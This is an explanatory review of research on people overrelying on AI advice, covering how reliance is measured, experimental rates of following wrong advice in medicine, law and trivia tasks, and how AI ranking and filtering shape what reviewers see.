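# Overreliance on AI advice in decisions, and methods for correcting it

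## What counts as relying on AI too much?

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong, or handing the system a decision it is not fit to make. AI advice here means any output that a person sees before making the decision themselves, such as a risk score shown to a judge setting bail, a suggested diagnosis, or a chatbot's answer to a question about a contract. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting correct advice when one's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice.

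Many institutions keep a person in charge of decisions that an AI system could make alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) lists lending, hiring and healthcare as fields where researchers and policymakers have called for a "human-in-the-loop", someone who can override the machine. This arrangement depends on the person being able to spot the machine's errors. If they can, the pair may reach complementary performance, deciding better together than either does alone. Otherwise, the person accepts wrong advice or replaces correct advice with wrong answers. General scepticism towards AI makes people accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice, so any useful measure of overreliance has to track both.

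### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

The vocabulary for describing overreliance comes from research on automation such as autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with such machines into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant overreliance, which can bias operators' decisions or lead them to monitor a system badly. Disuse meant neglecting a system, and they traced much of it to false alarms. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on the people working with it. This category is easy to forget because most later measures score only the person who takes the advice.

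Lee and See focus on trust in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. For disuse, they describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. They define trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will further their aims when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because they lack time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice from someone they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the case of a customer who distrusts the bank's adviser but concludes that following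 the advice is still the best option.

A questionnaire is a poor way to detect overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correlation between participants' self-rated reliance on the AI and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice people followed was right.

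### First answer, advice, final answer

To observe reliance directly, researchers borrowed the judge-advisor system from older work on human advisers. The person making the decision, called the "judge", first answers alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues used this procedure in a study where 200 people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's classification, and could then change their answer.

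Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice helps researchers tell whether the person relied on it. Suppose that a doctor's final report and an AI system's output both read "benign". The doctor may have relied on the AI or ignored it, and the record would look the same. If the doctor had already written "benign" before seeing the output, the case cannot show which happened. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes every case in which the first answer matches the advice. A high rate of agreement with an AI is by itself weak evidence of reliance, since two competent judges will often agree without consulting each other.

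A worked example helps with the remaining cases. Take a yes/no task with 100 cases, in which the AI is right in 80 and the person, working alone, in 70. Both are right in 56 cases, only the person in 14, only the AI in 24, and neither in 6. In a yes/no task two wrong answers are the same answer, so the person and the AI disagree in 38 cases, the 24 plus the 14. Four outcomes are possible there:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
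|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 7 |

Schemmer and colleagues condense the four outcomes into two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right = 18 ÷ 24 = 75%
- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong = 7 ÷ 14 = 50%

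Final accuracy is 56 + 18 + 7 = 81% if the person keeps every answer the AI confirmed. Someone who always knew whether to believe their own answer or the AI's would reach 56 + 24 + 14 = 94%. In the last six cases both answers are wrong, so choosing between them can't produce a correct one.

Neither ratio means much without the other. A person who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches gets the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to more correct switches than explanations listing features of the case, but fewer correct refusals than no explanation. A researcher who computed only relative AI reliance would have missed the second result and reported a success.

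Adding the two ratios gives a quick check on whether people can tell right advice from wrong, which researchers call discrimination. If someone switches in a fixed share of disagreements, whatever the quality of the advice, the ratios add up to 100%. A higher sum indicates some discrimination. In the example the sum is 125%. In the part of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment where participants saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%, a sum of 101.5%. These participants switched in roughly 30% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong, which suggests they were mostly just reluctant to switch. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Their reluctance to switch did participants little harm here because the researchers had chosen the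 reviews so that the AI, which was 86% accurate overall, was wrong on half of them.

### One behaviour, several rates of overreliance

Researchers have not settled on these definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and sorted them into three groups. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. By this measure, a person overrelies whenever their final answer matches wrong advice, even if they had given the same answer before seeing the advice. Another ten used the two ratios above. The remaining two examined whether the technology dominates the person, for better or worse, using a scheme that names each of the eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and final answers.

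The choice of definition changes the rate of overreliance a good deal. In the 100-case example, the AI is wrong 20 times, and the person's final answer matches the wrong advice in 13 of those cases. In 7 of the 13 they gave up a right answer, and in the other 6 their own answer was already wrong. The traditional rate of overreliance is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Counting only the 14 cases where the AI was wrong and the person started with the right answer, the rate is 7 out of 14, or 50%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 7 cases by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18%. Comparing rates of overreliance across studies therefore requires checking the denominator first.

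Each version has merit. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a major ethical difference whether AI advice led somebody to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. But if the person is there to catch the AI's errors, the six shared errors are also failures of oversight, and the patient or loan applicant is no better off because the person was wrong from the start.

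The judge-advisor set-up has its own drawbacks. In many workplaces, people see the AI's recommendation together with the case, so they don't form an independent first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people who commit to a first answer may anchor on it, so the procedure itself could reduce the reliance it is supposed to measure. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure with two or more steps, and 20 recruited novices, often for tasks far removed from their jobs.

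The four outcomes also fit yes/no tasks best. With three possible diagnoses, as in the study by von Felten and colleagues (cold, influenza or dengue), a person can switch from one wrong answer to another, which is neither a correct switch nor the loss of a right answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Reliance is harder still to measure on personal and moral questions because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, they may have no single right answer. Without one, researchers can't count how often people follow wrong advice. They can only apply the other half of the definition, delegating a decision that the system is not fit to make, and that requires a judgement about who should decide what.

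### Higher accuracy without better discrimination

Schoeffer and colleagues show why it can be misleading to replace the ratios with the seemingly simpler test of whether people decide more accurately with the AI than without it. They separate the quantity of reliance, which is the share of recommendations a person follows, from its quality, which is how well the person picks which ones to follow.

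Imagine someone with no ability to tell right advice from wrong, who follows a share *A* of the recommendations of an AI with accuracy *p*. This person follows right advice in *A* × *p* of all cases and overrides wrong advice in (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*). On a yes/no task, the expected accuracy is the sum:

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *A*

If the AI is right more than half the time, 2*p* − 1 is positive and accuracy rises with every extra recommendation the person follows. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, blindly following half its advice gives 50% accuracy, following 90% gives 74%, and following all of it gives 80%. The same holds if the person starts from their own answers. In the 100-case example, someone who switched to the AI's answer at random in a share *s* of the disagreements would expect 70 + 10*s* right answers, even though they had learned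 nothing about when the AI fails. They would expect 70 if they never switched, 75 if they switched half the time, and 80 if they always did.

An interface that only makes people follow more of an AI's advice can therefore look like an improvement, because accuracy can rise as a result. Schoeffer and colleagues construct a case in which an AI is 70% accurate and people blindly follow half of its advice, which gives them 50% accuracy. One hypothetical intervention cuts the share of advice followed to 30%, and all the advice people still follow is right. Another raises the share to 90%, but the only advice people still reject is right. Both interventions bring accuracy to 60%.

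Real experiments show similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart, though the test could have missed a small difference. Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which participants followed about 86% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. The participants' final decisions were right 61.5% of the time, less often than the AI alone. They overrode right recommendations in 10.0% of all cases and wrong ones in 4.1%, roughly what overriding at random would produce.

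A person who follows the AI blindly can't expect to beat it, so beating it is some evidence that a person can tell good recommendations from bad. This evidence is weaker when there are few cases, because the person may just have been lucky. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in 60 of 100 cases, a person who follows 95 of its recommendations, chosen at random, will outscore it about 31% of the time. In the worked example, the 81% score beats the AI's 80% by only one case, so it would be weak evidence of this ability.

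Underreliance puts a firmer limit on how accurate a person can be. An AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases leaves only ten errors to correct. A person who overrides more than 20 of its recommendations must therefore reject more right ones than wrong ones, and cannot be more accurate than the AI, however skillfully they choose which to override.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in the literature. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the AI more. But when researchers examine such results case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow the AI less.

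Their way out is to define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and to compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker. This ideal figure sees the case and both answers, draws the correct statistical conclusions and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. A person overrelies if their level is above the ideal one and underrelies if it is below. The method then needs four scores, which the 100-case example can supply:

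1. The baseline is the best score available from always following the same party. Always following the AI gives 80.
2. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score, 94 if the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement. The 14 points between baseline and benchmark are all that there is to gain from having both a person and an AI.
3. The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The person went with the AI in 25 of the 38 disagreements (18 rightly, 7 wrongly), against an ideal of 24. Forced to accept 25, the ideal decision-maker would take the 24 right recommendations and one wrong one, and score 93.
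4. The person's actual score is 81.

The loss from relying too much or too little is (94 − 93) ÷ 14, or about 7% of the possible gain. The loss from poor discrimination is (93 − 81) ÷ 14, or about 86%. The remaining 7% is the one point by which the person beat the baseline. This person gave up half of the right answers that the AI contradicted. Yet they follow the AI almost exactly as often as they should, but in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust the AI less would barely help them.

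The benchmark depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad. If nothing in a case signals that the AI is wrong, they can't, and the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in all 38 disagreements, because it is right in 24 of them. The benchmark would then drop to the baseline of 80, and by that standard the person in the example relies on the AI too little. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for random errors, and limit their own measure to tasks where a good share of the errors follow a pattern that people might detect. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) similarly define appropriate reliance as relying on the system in situations where it is more accurate than humans. On this view, following wrong advice is a mistake of judgement only if the person could have known better, and counting outcomes does not show whether they could.

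Guo and colleagues' measure does take this into account, but it requires estimating what an ideal decision-maker could have known. That is difficult when each case is a unique text, because a statistical model can memorise the answers and make the ideal look better than it is. They therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound.

Guo and colleagues' reanalyses of earlier experiments are the best argument for comparing participants with an ideal decision-maker. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from consulting them, so people using the AI could hardly have outperformed it. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were, and they outperformed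 both the AI and people working alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance had kept explanations from helping further. Guo and colleagues confirm that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. They conclude that explanations should show people where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of raising or lowering their overall trust in it. A confidence score could do this, but only if the AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

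## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and why?

Published rates of people following wrong AI advice run from about 7% to over 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count and how often they have the AI give wrong advice. It is harder to establish why people follow wrong advice than to show that they do, but whether a confidence score or any other remedy can work depends on the causes.

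### Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

Following AI advice is usually reasonable, which makes overreliance hard to study. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, therefore ran five experiments with an AI that was nearly always wrong on the questions asked. Their 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash. Stronger models often answered the questions correctly, so the experiments don't measure how accurate AI is in general.

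In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The drop was about as large when people saw the AI's answer on screen without their asking for it.

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were correct 9.2% of the time, against 27.5% for those without AI. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, against 29.6 for those without. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so both groups should have known about equally many answers. Having AI must therefore have led participants to miss about two thirds of the questions they would have gotten right without it, or more if the AI supplied some correct answers. *Beyond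 AI advice* (2026) similarly compares groups with and without AI to estimate how often people accept advice when nobody has recorded their first answers.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In one experiment, participants saw a reminder of these terms at every question. The stakes raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%, and their accuracy from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But they still answered 92% of the questions, and by these averages they would have lost about 6 cents per question. People without AI, who declined 41%, would have lost half a cent per question.

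Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer but can be solved with careful thought. Participants also had a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

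These rates apply only to wrong advice, which the researchers made unusually common. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and people accept 73% of its errors, they will make about 4 wrong decisions per 100 by following it. The acceptance rate could also be different with a more reliable AI, since people may check it less. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't answer this question.

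### Doctors and pathologists

Professional training might make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

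The AI's labels had no bearing on recovery or on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Treated, "high" patients | Treated, "low" patients | Rating, "high" | Rating, "low" | Correct rating |
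|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug that does nothing | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Acting on the labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the "low" ones, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To notice this, participants had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but on average they left only three of the 30 "high" patients untreated. Their error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated and so had a fair chance to notice that these recovered as often as the treated ones, yet they still rated the useless drug at 47.

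The task was much simpler than medical practice. Doctors normally know a patient's history, but here they had only the label and the outcome. Vinas and colleagues also didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, so many participants may have assumed someone had.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) came closer to real working conditions by using genuine tissue images and a functioning AI. They asked 28 pathology experts, over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with the AI's estimates on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of 25%. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

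Those 38 cases make up the study's "7% automation bias rate". This can't be compared with the 73% from Shaw and Nave's experiments, because Rosbach and colleagues divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. The share of wrong recommendations that experts accepted must be higher than 7%. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert may give different answers when looking at the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI. More experts crossed the line wrongly than rightly, but the experts' estimates were closer to the truth overall with the AI, off by about 12 percentage points instead of 14.

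### How far advice moves an estimate

With numerical estimates, people can follow advice part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, following the advice has increased the error from 2 points to 8 and wrongly moved the estimate above the 25% threshold. If the true figure is 35%, the same adjustment has reduced the error from 15 points to 5 and moved the estimate to the correct side of the threshold. Weight of advice therefore measures only how much people rely on advice, and researchers need the true value to judge whether that reliance helped.

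A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and undefined if their first estimate already matched it. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final estimate and the advice. This variant doesn't show whether the person moved towards the advice or away from it. For example, a pathologist who estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and then goes down to 10% has a weight of advice of −0.5. On the variant they score 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, the same as someone who moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate.

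The pathologists averaged 0.51 on this variant. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and a study of general practitioners who gave an AI's cancer risk estimates a weight of about 0.54. So people seem to give AI more weight than they usually give other advisers, but that does not make it too much. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

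Best weight = variance of the person's errors ÷ (variance of the person's errors + variance of the AI's errors)

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's, the best weight is 1 ÷ (1 + ¼) = 0.8, so someone who moves only halfway toward the AI's estimate is relying on it too little.

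### Why people accept wrong advice

One proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust too little. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts the classic 1974 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel gave no information about the answer, so any influence it had was a mistake. Anchoring is much harder to prove with AI advice, which usually does contain information.

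In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one. Poor AI estimates influenced them less, but still shifted their answers. The researchers interpreted this as anchoring, but experts who were sensibly combining two sources would do the same if they couldn't reliably tell which AI estimates were poor. A 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues tried to isolate anchoring by varying how much time people had to adjust away from the AI's recommendation. People predicting whether students would pass a class rejected wrong recommendations more often when they had 25 seconds per student than when they had less. Collins objects that the result barely reached statistical significance, and that people may have deferred to the AI unless they saw a reason not to, rather than adjusting away from an anchor.

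Accepting an answer also takes less effort than working one out. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In their third experiment, some participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. So people could have caught more errors than they normally did, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Saving effort explains the film experiments less well, because the easiest response there was to leave the answer blank, which Marcoccia and colleagues counted as declining, and hardly anyone with AI did so.

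The evidence on time pressure is mixed. When Rosbach and colleagues imposed a 10-second countdown on half of the images, the pathologists' average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They wrongly crossed the 25% line 19 times both with and without the countdown. These errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points instead of 19, but there were very few cases to compare. A countdown may also poorly imitate the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from a backlog of samples. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people were less accurate overall under time limits but still relied heavily on the chatbot.

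People may also misjudge their own ability. To decide whether to follow advice, they need some idea of how likely they are to be right without it, and access to AI seems to distort that estimate. In the film experiments, confidence more than doubled while accuracy fell sharply. Shaw and Nave also found that using the chatbot made people more confident even when it led them into errors. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when an answer reads smoothly, people need less knowledge of their own before they feel ready to reply.

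People who know the subject are somewhat less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years in the field relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, though this second link was weak. Those who felt more confident with the AI on screen relied on it more. Their confidence may have led them to rely on the AI, or relying on it may have made them more confident, because people may feel surer of an estimate once the AI agrees with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a 2026 experiment with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, in which an AI's wrong but well-worded skin diagnoses had much less influence on people with more clinical training, though they still had some.

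### The cost of disagreeing

Participants in these experiments had little or no money at stake, whereas doctors who wrongly override an AI may have to defend themselves in court. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) describes a series of simulated malpractice cases that test how jurors would react. In the main study, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan.

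In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the description didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. In the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Jurors therefore judge a radiologist more harshly for wrongly overriding an AI than for making the same mistake without one. If the AI made the same mistake, they judge the radiologist no more harshly, and perhaps a little less. So a radiologist who only wants to avoid blame has reason to agree with the AI whether or not it is right.

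Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI errs, and when the radiologist had read the scan twice. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient dropped from half to a third once jurors knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had again flagged a bleed that the radiologist rejected. When the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

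None of these studies measured whether radiologists change their readings out of fear. Fear of blame should lead mainly to more acceptance of false alarms, the "defensive medicine" that Bernstein worries about, because wrongly accepting an AI's alarm usually leads to an unnecessary follow-up scan, and the patient and the health system bear the cost. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

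### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Collins argues that researchers are too quick to call it a bias when people follow an AI that turns out to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that their AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases that matched that figure, but in the main part of their second experiment it was only about 60% accurate. Participants who trusted the researchers therefore had good reason to follow the AI unless they saw clear evidence against its advice. They did worse than people without AI when the AI was wrong, but better when it was right. Both effects would have remained unless participants had ignored the AI completely.

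Shaw and Nave's results also show that uncritical acceptance can improve accuracy. Access to their chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If people's behaviour stayed the same, an AI with accuracy *p* would help on average when 25 × *p* is greater than 15 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 37.5%. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

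Following wrong advice is still an error of judgement when people disregard evidence against it. By this standard, the film experiments show a bias, because participants gave up answers that many of them would have got right. The second experiment with doctors also shows one, because the doctors kept believing in a useless drug while watching untreated patients recover just as often. The pathologists' case is less clear, since nobody knows how many of the AI's errors they could have recognised.

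### Reviewers who caught most of the errors

People can do much better when advice is easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied debt collection cases in Los Angeles, where a creditor can win by default if the debtor doesn't respond. Before the court grants a default judgment, its staff are supposed to verify more than a dozen legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused them.

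A trial with 66 law students tested an AI assistant that assesses each requirement and links its conclusion to quotations or tables from the case file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without, and took about a quarter less time per requirement. Those with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students tended to get right, but caught most of its mistakes. They also scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, mostly by 1 to 3 points, but these differences were not statistically significant.

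Checking a quoted payment date takes seconds, while finding it in a file that averages 55 pages takes much longer. Participants in the other experiments could not verify the advice as quickly, and those answering the film questions could not verify it within the task. The students also had advantages over court staff, including a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. People with four minutes might check fewer quotations.

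Tedious experiments may also encourage overreliance. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked 47 people to guess the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with help from an AI that was wrong once in every five. Participants spent less time on each biography as they went on and accepted more wrong predictions. Among those who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted rate of accepting wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to 60% in the last five. These rates include cases where people would have made the same mistake unaided. Fatigue or boredom could explain the rise, but so could growing trust in the AI, and none of these explains why the rate was already about 47% at the start. Other participants did the task in ten short sessions, which didn't clearly help, perhaps because they found so many sessions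 annoying.

*Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed recent studies and concluded that the field largely neglects realistic decisions. Volunteers who judge film trivia have no reputation to protect and no colleague to ask, and they can't learn over months where a particular system tends to fail. Some of these differences should reduce overreliance at work, but heavy caseloads and the threat of lawsuits could increase it.

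### Combinations of people and AI against the better of the two

Most of the studies so far look at what happens when the AI is wrong, but the net effect of working with AI also depends on what happens when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in performance in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Measured against the better of the two, people with AI did 0.27 worse on decision tasks. They did 0.19 better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

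The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Overreliance can't explain this shortfall, because a person who accepts wrong advice makes the same mistake the AI would have made alone. The combination can do worse than the AI only if people wrongly override more right recommendations than they correct wrong ones. Overreliance explains why a combination fails to outperform the AI, but Collins concludes that the more common problem is people departing too much from good advice.

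Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people's changes to the AI's answers added a net four errors per 100 reviews. In classifying images of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is 17 more correct answers per 100 images than the AI gave alone. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

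Almost all of that evidence predates the widespread use of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. People with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, but only 171 of the comparisons included AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

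## What happens when the system has already chosen what is relevant?

An AI system can steer a decision without recommending anything. It can put some cases at the top of a queue, draw a box around part of an X-ray, shorten a long file to a page, or list only three of six options. These are all pre-built relevance structures, because they determine what a person attends to before judging. The term is only descriptive, and no standard scale exists for how strongly a ranking or a summary shapes judgement, so researchers study the effects, such as where people look and what they miss.

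The sociologist Alfred Schutz's posthumous *Reflections on the Problem of Relevance* (1970) examines why a person attends to one thing and ignores the rest. Schutz uses an ancient example in which a man enters a dim room and sees something coiled in the corner, either a rope or a snake. The coil catches his attention because it doesn't fit the room he expected, which Schutz calls topical relevance. The man then draws on what he knows about ropes and snakes to work out what it is (interpretational relevance). How long he keeps checking depends on what he wants and fears (motivational relevance).

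Schutz also distinguished between topics that people choose and topics that circumstances impose on them. A box on an X-ray imposes a topic. A summary does too, and it also limits the facts that readers can use to interpret the case. Readers keep their own purposes but can apply them only to what they see. A judge who cares about a defendant's family can't consider it if the summary leaves it out and the judge doesn't open the file.

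### How cases drop out of sight

Suppose a hospital department receives 1,000 referral letters, 20 of them urgent, and a doctor has time to read 50.

1. An AI system filters the letters. It sets 900 aside as routine and keeps 100, including 18 of the urgent ones.
2. The system ranks the remaining 100, and 16 of the 18 urgent letters land in the top 50.
3. The doctor reads the top 50 and recognises 15 of the 16 urgent letters.
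4. Nobody judges the other 950 letters, four of which are urgent.

The doctor finds 15 of the 20 urgent letters, or 75%. But a record of the doctor's decisions would show only one urgent letter missed out of 16. The other four would be missing from that record and from the usual measures of reliance, because the doctor never gave an answer on them. Checking a sample of the discarded letters might not reveal the problem either. If two of 900 discarded letters were urgent, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 21% chance of including at least one of them.

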